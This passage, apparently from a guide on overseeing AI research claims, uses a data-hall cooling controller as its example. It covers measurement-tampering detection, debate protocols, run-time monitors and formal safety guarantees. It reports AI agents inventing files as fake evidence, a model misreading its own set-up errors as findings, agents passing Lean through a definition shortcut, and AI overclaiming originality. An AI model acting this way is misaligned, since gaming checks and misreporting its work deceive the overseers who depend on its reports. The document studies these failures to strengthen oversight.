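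Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, hoping that it would internally represent whether the outcome had really occurred. They then compared four main methods with simple baselines, such as training a detector only on the trusted set:

- **Tampering probe:** a small classifier learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict one another, since failed tampering may leave contradictions.
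- **Dirtiness probe:** a classifier learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
- **Concept erasure:** the researchers remove the model's information about whether all the measurements are positive, then train a classifier on the trusted set.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning:** the researchers leave the combined result out of the training for part of the untrusted set, so that the model has less reason to learn what successful tampering looks like.

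| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Methods that beat the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" in a simulated vault | Three properties of the vault's contents | All four |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | Tampering probe (best), dirtiness probe, concept erasure |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version | Tampering probe (best), dirtiness probe |
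| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Whether it passes each test | None |

The tampering probe was the most useful method overall, but it was far from reliable. On the generated stories, none of the four methods came close to a detector trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. All four failed on function correctness, the dataset most like a problem developers already face. Roger and colleagues suggest that this dataset may have been unfair to the methods, because it contains no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence.

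The examples were also fixed, so no AI system was trying to evade the detectors. Other researchers were slow to take up the benchmark, although one has since published a model that predicts measurements for others to build on. Some later work studies the behavior of AI agents instead of constructed examples. Guo and colleagues caught agents inventing a file and presenting it as a download, which is faking evidence in much the same sense, though those tests involved files rather than physical instruments.

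The tampering probe's partial success suggests that the data hall's operator should store each thermometer's reading separately, because an average would hide a contradiction between readings.

### AI-run laboratories and machines

There is much less evidence about AI systems that control physical equipment. Zhu and Cai's review covers work published up to August 2026 and describes several demonstrations. In one, an AI system called Coscientist designed and ran chemistry experiments, but the researchers evaluated it on only six tasks. A few demonstrations can show that a system works, but not how often it misreports the state of its equipment. The review is selective, so it may have missed some relevant tests.

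One study tested AI agents on an atomic-force microscope, an instrument that maps surfaces with a tiny probe. Models that answered questions about the subject well didn't reliably operate the instrument well, and the agents sometimes departed from their instructions. An overseer therefore shouldn't infer from a good written explanation that an AI system carried out a physical procedure correctly.

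Better connections between AI systems and machines don't solve this problem. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, which gives AI agents a common way to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Devices can use it to report their safety limits, but Zhu and Cai point out that nothing guarantees these limits are accurate or complete. The demonstrations came from Anthropic and its partner laboratories, and some failures still required an expert's physical insight.

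Zhu and Cai recommend introducing such systems in stages. Tests on real hardware should start with harmless materials, conservative limits and independent measurements. After supervised trials, the testers should introduce faults, poor calibration and disagreement between sensors, and only then let the system run unattended for longer. In the data hall, the operator could start with electric heaters instead of servers, so that a wrong temperature reading would do little damage.

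## Deciding what people review and how

The revised report on the cooling controller ends with the claim that the controller is safe to install. The proof, the simulation logs and the thermometer readings are all relevant to this claim, but a person has to judge how much risk of overheating an 18% cut in fan energy would justify. Reviewers have limited time and make mistakes, so the operator should choose carefully what to have them review.

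### Which claims need a person

A person needs to review conclusions because a conclusion can be wrong even when every number behind it is right. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the models' token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own set-up. A program that checked the 22% against the log would have found the figure correct and missed the error.

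Claims of importance and novelty also need review by someone who knows the field. In June 2026, the First Proof project tested AI systems on research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI solutions to one problem borrowed phrases, terms and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. A reviewer can't easily find a missing citation like this by checking in a database that the listed references exist. An AI system's own account of its originality is poor evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a new way to train models. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human method, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

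A person should also read any formal statement that matters, because a proof assistant can't check whether the statement matches what the claim's author meant. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions one group of agents whose work on 34 of 71 tasks was accepted by Lean because of a shortcut in a definition.

Value judgements also need a person, since more evidence may not settle them. Whoever would be responsible if a hall overheated should decide how much risk is acceptable. That is usually a manager, not the engineer who read the logs. People's remaining work is to review whatever the other checks left unresolved, such as a number that a program couldn't trace to a result file.

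### Allocating the hours

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being wrong, acting on the error would cause a loss of *c*, and a reviewer who spends *h* hours on the claim would catch the error with probability *d*. On average, the review prevents a loss of *pcd*, or *pcd*/*h* per hour.

The operator has one engineer for eight hours, and makes these rough guesses:

| Question for the engineer | Chance of error | Cost of acting on it | Chance of catching it | Hours | Expected saving | Saving per hour |
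|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the six crashed simulations point to a fault? | 20% | $300,000 | 60% | 4 | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| Does the formal statement match the claim? | 5% | $400,000 | 80% | 2 | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| Does the installed software follow the rule in the proof? | 10% | $400,000 | 50% | 5 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Is the cited study's saving really similar? | 50% | $2,000 | 90% | 1 | $900 | $900 |
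| Is the Lean proof valid? | 0.01% | $400,000 | 10% | 20 | $4 | $0.20 |

The claim about the study is the most likely to be wrong, but it ranks fourth because little depends on it. Rereading the proof comes last despite the high stakes, because several kernels have already accepted it and a tired engineer is unlikely to find any remaining error.

Working down the list in order of saving per hour, the engineer examines the crashes and the formal statement in six hours. The software check doesn't fit into the remaining two hours, so the engineer looks at the study instead, for a total expected saving of $52,900. With a ninth hour, the engineer would do better to check the crashes and the software, for an expected saving of $56,000. Ranking by saving per hour works well only when each task is short compared with the time available.

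The chance of catching an error is probably the least certain column. If the engineer would find a fault behind the crashes only 20% of the time, that review saves $12,000 instead of $36,000, and the best eight-hour plan includes the software check instead. The calculation also leaves out the cost of false alarms, when a reviewer blocks a sound claim. To estimate realistic rates for catches and false alarms, an operator has to look at how well people review AI output in practice.

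### Refereeing AI-written mathematics

First Proof's first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that AI systems make mistakes that no human who understood the words would make. Referees used to checking human papers may therefore look for mistakes in the wrong places.

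For the second round, the organisers recruited 30 referees to review 39 solutions to ten problems. Each solution was at most 12 pages long and went to two or three referees. The referees met for two days at Harvard. If all 30 worked both days, the meeting took about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would keep one referee busy for nearly five years, and many of them are probably harder to read. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that AI may produce proofs faster than mathematicians can verify, explain and absorb them.

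The referees accepted at least one solution for seven of the ten problems, counting those that needed only minor revisions. They repeatedly found that AI solutions covered the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A referee who spreads their time evenly over such a proof will spend most of it on the routine parts. It's better to start with the step on which the rest of the proof depends.

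Nobody measured how many errors the referees missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of the refereed solutions to test an AI proof checker, and counted 24 distinct errors in 13 of them. It treated the referees' list of errors as complete, so a real error that the AI checker found but every referee missed would presumably have counted as a false alarm.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, suggests that experts can miss many errors. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people also reviewed them, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors.

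AI reviewers also miss errors, and repeating the same kind of review may not help, so a run of clean reviews can be weak evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper that went through 12 rounds of review by leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI with no errors found. OSVerify, a tool built on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real. The tool also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints Liu reports on. Liu's group built OSVerify and these are selected cases, so they don't show how often it works.

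People can save time by starting with what an AI reviewer flags. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 AI-written proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained members of the research team confirmed that 26 were. In the other three, the AI had proved exactly what the statement asked for, but the judge had compared its proof with a longer human one that covered an extra case. Checking 29 flagged proofs is far quicker than checking hundreds, but it can't reveal errors the judge didn't flag.

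### Grading AI research output

Epoch AI grades models on its own work, using the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that this still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

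The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models hadn't reached the standard on any task either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An overseer therefore can't use a model's benchmark scores to estimate its chance of error on real work.

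The October results also suggest that reviewers should spend more of their time on open-ended tasks that call for judgement, since the models did better on clearly defined ones, such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the group now partly automates that step.

Software shows the same gap between passing a test and being good enough to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent's code passed the automated tests on 38% of tasks, but reviewers read 15 samples and judged none ready to use. They estimated that each would take a person 42 minutes to fix. That model is long out of date, but when METR (2026) repeated the exercise with later models, the maintainers of three software projects would still have rejected many of the changes that passed. A person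 therefore needs to check any claim that something is "ready", even in a field with unusually good automatic checks.

### When an explanation makes errors harder to see

Reviewers often see an AI system's answer together with its explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, from April 2026, examines whether the explanation helps them. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether AI answers to competition-style mathematics problems were correct, sometimes seeing only the answer and sometimes also the explanation. Their judgments were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it.

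Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference comes to about four judgements out of 152. Chance could easily explain that, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations do harm. But if the explanations had been any use for finding errors, they should have produced a visible gain, because half of the answers in the sample were wrong.

The researchers then tested explanations from many models, using AI raters in place of students. Plain accuracy would overstate the skill of a rater who approves everything, so they sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the explanation, and averaged the raters' accuracy across the groups. On this measure, a rater who approves everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

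On this measure, more accurate models tended to do worse. Training raised one small model's accuracy on school arithmetic by 56 percentage points but barely changed how easy its explanations were to check. One stage of that training, which teaches a model to give answers that raters prefer, made its errors harder to catch. Among wrong answers that a rater had accepted without seeing the explanation, the share that raters caught with the explanation fell from 72% to 60%.

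Adding new information to explanations helped. For mathematics, the researchers compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each statement and flagged the doubtful ones, with similar gains. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help. Making them sound less confident barely helped, because the models often failed to detect their own errors.

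The paper also summarises earlier experiments with similar findings. Explanations made people agree with AI systems more often, whether or not the systems were right. When people had to think for themselves first, they over-relied on the AI less, but they didn't get better at knowing when to rely on it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it difficult to give people meaningful help, in two studies where they judged answers with an AI system that was usually right.

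The engineer in the data hall should therefore record a verdict before reading the AI system's argument for the controller. The other checkers' results, including any disagreements between them, are more useful to the engineer than a well-written argument.

### Debates and critiques

If one persuasive AI system misleads reviewers, a second one arguing the other side might correct for this. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. In 2024 experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but when the judge had the same information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

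More recent experiments with people are somewhat encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points after a debate, and fell by about 1 point after a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue for one or both statements, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

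| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the gains are less impressive than they look. The individual judges started below that level, so part of their improvement could have come from losing a false belief without gaining a true one. The percentages match 53 correct answers from 92 people after the debate, which leaves a margin of error of about ten points. Even if the results are exact, a judge who is wrong four times in ten is too unreliable to decide a temperature limit. The judges were not experts, though, and an engineer who knows cooling systems should do better.

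When people discussed the question in a group after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, so collecting separate votes gave the benefit without a meeting. Across the individual and group experiments, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a post-debate confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer can therefore send low-confidence cases to someone else.

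A full debate may not be necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false rejections. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, and letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable improvement.

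In the other two pairings, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to prove that these were the causes, and all the judges were AI models. Still, both conditions make sense for human judges too. A critique of the controller is worth having if its author can see things the engineer can't and the engineer checks each objection against the logs. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

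### AI judges in place of people

On some tasks, AI judges are already more accurate than the people an overseer could easily hire. In the experiment with undergraduates, AI raters that had the explanation and could reason briefly were right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for the students. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues' leading AI judges chose the true statement 85–93% of the time before any debate, far more often than their human participants. This comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers had chosen many of them for their false beliefs. Still, being human doesn't make someone without the relevant knowledge a safer reviewer.

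The AI raters' agreement with the undergraduates was more modest, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. When the AI raters had only the answer and no room to reason, κ fell to 0.07 and their accuracy fell to 55%. How an overseer sets up an AI judge can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

AI judges are weakest as substitutes for experts on open-ended work. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a reviewer of AI output. Some of the systems in First Proof had built-in citation checks, but the referees still found many bad citations.

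Debate doesn't reliably improve AI judges either. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion sometimes led panels of AI judges to abandon the right answer. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up its answer if it was correct than if it was wrong. In mixed panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer.

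#### When the judge and the author are related

A check can be useful even when the same family of models writes the report and judges it. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the strong model and the judge came from the same developer, and false acceptances still fell in three. OSVerify ran on an OpenAI model when it found the mistakes in OpenAI's preprints. A model that reads the report afresh, with instructions to search for errors, can catch slips that the author would recognise if someone pointed them out.

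A judge from the same model family as the AI system will probably not catch errors that come from an assumption both models share, just as correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. If the AI system wrongly treats crashed simulations as harmless, a related model may well do the same. An overseer with only one family of models available should base the judge's verdict on something outside the models, such as the result of rerunning a simulation, and have a person decide what that result means.

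### Is the controller safe to install?

Before anyone can review this claim, the operator's managers need to define "safe". They could require that the inlet air stay below 27 °C at loads up to 400 kW, and that the old controller take over automatically if the thermometers disagree. As with a forecast, they should set these requirements before seeing the results.

Two engineers then compare the evidence with the standard. Each writes down a verdict and a confidence level without reading the AI system's argument or talking to the other. Afterwards, they read a critique by a model from a different developer, check its objections and revise their verdicts if necessary.

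On the evidence so far, they should reject the claim. The controller's sensor read 24 °C when the air was above 28 °C, and nobody has explained why six of the 50 simulations crashed. A supervised trial with electric heaters in place of servers is still an option and might supply the missing evidence.

Suppose that after repairs and a trial, one engineer approves the controller with 90% confidence and the other rejects it with 60%. A vote weighted by confidence would approve it. That rule did best in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment counted both kinds of error equally. In the data hall, a wrong rejection wastes some weeks of extra fan energy, while a wrong approval could cost $400,000 in servers, so the operator should install the controller only if both engineers approve.

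## Handling claims that mix several types

By the time the two engineers judged whether the controller was safe to install, checkers had dealt with the other claims in the AI system's report. But nobody had checked whether the thermal model describes this hall. The AI system never stated that as a claim, so nobody assigned it a type or sent it to a checker. Unless the model describes the hall, the operator can't conclude anything about the hall from the theorem.

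"Safe to install" is a mixed claim, meaning its truth depends on parts of different types. No single checker can settle it, and there may be gaps between the parts even if each one passes the right check. An auxiliary assumption is an unstated premise that bridges such a gap, for example that the model fits the hall.

### What the safety claim depends on

The theorem bears most directly on safety, but the claim that the hall is at 24 °C matters more than it seems. In the theorem's formal statement, the fans respond to the true temperature, whereas real fans respond to the controller's sensor. If the sensor sticks at 24 °C, the controller never turns the fans on, and the hall keeps warming. The proof is still valid, because it is about a hall whose controller always receives the true temperature.

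The 50 simulated runs matter for safety because six crashed. The other 44 are weak evidence that the hall will stay cool, since they probably used the same thermal model and would share its errors. The 18% saving, the cited study and the forecast for next month mainly affect how much risk is worth taking. If the forecast is wrong, the controller may not be worth using, but that error won't make the servers overheat.

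The safety claim also depends on the premises that the Lean proof left open, about the installed software, the load and the model's fit to the hall. The model's fit is probably the hardest of these to check, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish it well enough to support a guarantee.

### Can a proof cover a physical system?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in critical roles come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would have three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that model. In the data hall, these are the thermal model, the 27 °C limit and Lean.

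Andrew Dickson objected that such a guarantee covers only a simplified version of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but no guarantee about the landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also argued that a physical model needs detailed data about the starting conditions, and that any guarantee would hold only for a short time. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the related complaint that the approach just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

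Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They write that we couldn't use even a perfect model of physics alone to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Their best answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and using a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because causing damage can take much less knowledge than ruling it out, as when someone overheats a data hall by switching off the fans.

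#### Replacing an exact model with a safe bound

According to the reply to the critics, a model doesn't have to predict the exact temperature, as long as the true temperature never exceeds the model's upper bound. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, can support a proof even if it is vague about many things.

The thermal model from the Lean theorem shows how this works. Suppose the real hall can warm by up to δ degrees a minute more than the model predicts, and the sensor can read up to *e* degrees too low. There are two cases:

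- **Fans off:** The sensor reads below 25 °C, so the true temperature is below 25 + *e*. A full load adds at most one degree in the next minute, and the model's error adds at most δ, so the temperature stays below 26 + *e* + δ.
- **Fans on:** The fans remove at least 100 kW more than the servers produce, which lowers the modelled temperature by at least 0.25 °C a minute. The real temperature therefore doesn't rise if δ is at most 0.25.

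A hall that starts below 27 °C therefore stays below it if δ ≤ 0.25 and *e* + δ ≤ 1. The model could miss 100 kW of heat, a quarter of the full load, and the conclusion would still hold.

The vague assumption that the model describes this hall has now become two claims that the operator can test by measurement. The first is that the hall never warms more than 0.25 °C a minute faster than predicted, and the second is that the sensor never reads more than 0.75 °C too low. The other thermometers have already shown that the second claim is false.

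Measurements cover only the conditions in which they were taken, so a trial in January provides little evidence about a July heatwave or a broken fan. The reply to the critics therefore recommends a run-time monitor, which compares new observations with the model and switches to a more conservative controller if they don't match. The monitor would need its own thermometer and would have to act quickly, because at full load with no cooling, the modelled hall warms from 25 °C to 27 °C in two minutes.

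With a good backup, the operator can also prove an easier claim. The proof can show that the new controller never takes the hall to a state from which the old controller couldn't recover, rather than that the new controller is always safe. The operator would still need evidence that the old controller works and that the switch happens in time.

#### Where the dispute stands

The limits of this approach are not yet known. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". The UK research agency ARIA backed a £59 million programme on the approach but dropped a planned funding call for systems in which software controls physical equipment. It is now concentrating on cybersecurity.

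The change of plan isn't much evidence for Dickson's side. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis, attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, added in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that work on information technology gives faster feedback. But the change does mean fewer of the demonstrations that could have answered Dickson. The success that Ammann cites in *Safeguarded AI* comes from an earlier American project, in which a helicopter's formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers. That result is impressive, but it concerns software, where the critics already accept that proofs work.

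For an overseer, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dickson is right that the Lean proof alone doesn't cover the hall, but the proof shows which quantities to measure and how much error is tolerable, which is more than the operator would learn from a series of uneventful nights.

### Which assumption failed?

Suppose an accurate thermometer reads 29 °C in the hall, where the theorem implied the temperature would stay below 27 °C. The proof is valid, so at least one of the assumptions connecting it to the hall must be false, but the reading doesn't show which one.

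Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and Willard Van Orman Quine. It holds that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with its auxiliary assumptions. As Gillies explains, if a theory *T* and the auxiliary assumptions *A* together imply an observation *O*, and *O* doesn't occur, then *T* and *A* can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up.

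His example is the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, the orbit of Uranus didn't match predictions from Newton's theory. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but there was no extra planet, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

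In the data hall, a stuck sensor is the obvious explanation, and further readings can test it. In the model, the temperature keeps rising when the fans are off, by 0.25 °C a minute even at a load of only 100 kW. If the servers are drawing that much and the hall is still at 29 °C an hour later, a stuck sensor can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the real fans never stop completely, in which case the model is wrong too, though in a harmless direction.

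The forecast of a 10% saving has the same problem, because it depends on both a theory of the hall and an instrument. Suppose the old controller uses 1,000 kWh and the new one uses 900 kWh, a saving of 10%. A fan meter that always reads 5% too high still gives the right percentage, because the error cancels. But if the meter adds 100 kWh to each total, the saving appears to be only 9.1%, and the operator marks a correct forecast as wrong.

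#### What this means for sorting claims

Quine extended the thesis to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he also rejected a sharp boundary between statements that are true by meaning and those that are true because of facts. If he was right, a claim's type isn't fixed. "The hall stays below 27 °C" calls for a proof if the overseer takes the thermal model for granted, and for a measurement if the overseer doubts the model.

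Sorting is still useful, even though a determined defender could rescue any claim by blaming an auxiliary assumption. Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that a belief isn't reasonable just because logic permits it. An AI system could defend its claim of 24 °C by supposing that two thermometers of different kinds both failed in the same direction. That is possible, but the operator has no reason to believe it.

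Sorting claims by type is still useful if overseers recognize that the evidence suited to a type settles a claim only when certain assumptions hold. A checker should list those assumptions with its verdict. When a later observation conflicts with an accepted claim, the overseer can check the listed assumptions, starting with those that are easy to test or already doubtful.

### Correct numbers, wrong conclusion

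The same correct numbers can fit several conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a strong correlation between violent video games and playground aggression. The games might make children aggressive, but aggressive children might also seek out the games, or something like bullying might cause both. Rechecking the correlation wouldn't show which explanation is right.

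AI research systems face this problem whenever they change several things at once. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes one such system, XCIENTIST, which designed a memory system for AI agents. The memory system's score for agreement with reference answers rose from 0.306 to 0.391, and it used 64% fewer tokens per query. These results support the claim that the whole design worked, but they don't show which component caused the improvement, because XCIENTIST hadn't tested the design with some of them removed.

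An average can also hide a failure. XCIENTIST developed a method for solving heat equations, and its average rank over three benchmarks improved from 6.33 in the first version to 2.33 in the final one. But on one benchmark, the final version's error was 0.151, compared with 0.107 for an earlier version and 0.007 for the best rival. If the operator's hall resembled that benchmark, it would be misleading to say that the final version is better, even though the figures are accurate.

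### True sentences, false paragraph

True statements can mislead through their order and context, even without an explicit conclusion. Suppose the AI system reports, "The controller ran overnight at 400 kW. The inlet air stayed below 27 °C." The first sentence is true of Monday's trial, in which the hall overheated, and the second is true of Tuesday's trial, which ran at 150 kW. A checker that verifies each sentence separately will find a log entry for each and accept both.

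Many automatic factuality scores work this way. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the widely used FActScore method, which splits a text into short facts, checks each against a source and reports the share that the source supports. The method assumes that each fact is clearly either supported or not, that every fact matters equally, and that items in the source don't conflict or overlap. The paragraph about the two trials would score 100%, and a report with 19 correct minor facts and one wrong temperature limit would score 95%.

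*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) studies paragraphs that combine facts about different people or things with the same name. Annotators matched each fact, out of context, to a Wikipedia page, then counted how many subjects the paragraph mixed. The paper proposes a modified score, D-FActScore, that takes account of the paragraph, but acknowledges that reading the narrative makes the score somewhat subjective. An operator could apply the same test to the trials by writing the date and run number beside each fact. If one paragraph has two dates, someone should read it as a whole.

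Statements extracted from the same text can also contradict one another, as *FactReasoner* (2025) notes in its instructions for splitting a text. Checking each statement against a different document could miss the contradiction.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the operator assigns probabilities to three parts of the safety argument:

| Part | Probability |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means what the engineer thinks it means | 0.99 |
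| The installed software follows the rule in the theorem | 0.9 |
| The hall and its sensor stay within the permitted errors | 0.8 |

The argument needs all three parts to hold, and the probability that they do can't exceed 0.8, the probability of the weakest part. The parts' chances of failure are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. In the worst case, the failures never happen together, so their chances add up to 0.31, leaving a 0.69 probability that all three parts hold. If the parts are independent, that probability is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.71.

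Shared causes of failure make backup sensors less reliable, but they have the opposite effect here. One failure is enough to break the argument, so a second at the same time does no further harm. If the failures tend to coincide, the probability moves towards 0.80.

The calculation also shows where more checking would help. Making the formal statement certain would raise the total only from 0.71 to 0.72. A trial that raised the third probability from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise the total to 0.85.

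Small chances of model error can also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a proven policy should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 28-day trial has 40,320 one-minute steps. With an ε of one in a million, the bound is 96%, but with one in 100,000 it is 67%. The bound is pessimistic for a model that either fits the hall all month or doesn't fit it at all.

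None of these figures is the probability that the hall is safe, since a hall can stay cool even if the argument for its safety is wrong. They also depend on the operator having thought of every part, because leaving out an assumption has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1. A fourth necessary part with a probability of 0.9 would lower the independent figure from 0.71 to 0.64.

### Writing out the missing premises

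The most direct remedy is to turn the auxiliary assumptions into claims and give each one its own check:

| Missing premise | Check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The hall never warms by more than 0.25 °C a minute beyond the model's prediction | Independent thermometers during a trial with heaters | Not tested |
| The controller's sensor never reads more than 0.75 °C too low | A calibrated thermometer beside it | False: at least 4.5 °C too low |
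| The installed software follows the rule in the theorem | Comparison of the code with the rule, or a proof about the code | Not checked |
| The servers never draw more than 400 kW | A power meter and a limit on the supply | Not checked |
| No server's inlet is hotter than the modelled temperature | Thermometers at several racks | Not checked |

The last premise is easy to overlook, because the model has one temperature for the whole hall and a real hall has hot spots.

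As AI systems take over proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find the hidden ones. She also points out that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to think it is about the system in question. A second AI model could draft the list of premises, preferably one that hasn't seen the first model's argument. But no list will be complete. For example, a successful heater trial supports the first premise only if the hall behaves similarly in summer, which is another assumption. The operator has to stop somewhere, and a sensible place is where the backup controller would limit the damage from a mistake.

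#### Checking the whole as well as the parts

After the separate checks, someone should reread the original report alongside all the verdicts. This step can use a question from the annotation guidelines in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), where annotators judge whether the full set of extracted facts captures the meaning of the original sentence, misses only minor elements, or distorts the meaning. Annotators must also keep a conditional such as "If X, Y" as one claim.

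This brings back the general judge that routing was partly meant to replace. But the judge's job is now easier, because it can treat the numbers and the proof as checked and focus on how they fit together. It can still miss an assumption that everyone involved takes for granted.

#### Tracking drift between claims and evidence

A claim can also lose its support during a project. XCIENTIST once set out to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding a correction to its predictions, but the first version of the code replaced the model instead, so its results would not have shown whether the planned correction worked.

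*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* calls an unresolved mismatch of this kind claim drift. XCIENTIST tries to prevent it by recording the sources behind each design, the changes to the design, and the code and comparisons needed to support each conclusion. The paper's audit asked whether cited sources supported the design ideas, whether the code matched the design, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. It covered three research tasks and compared XCIENTIST with three other systems:

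| | XCIENTIST | Other three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Links between claims and evidence | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches | 3 | 14 |
| Links that the audit couldn't verify | 26 | 172 |
| Confirmed mismatches after a wider search | 4 | 48 |
| Links still unverified after that search | 3 | 25 |

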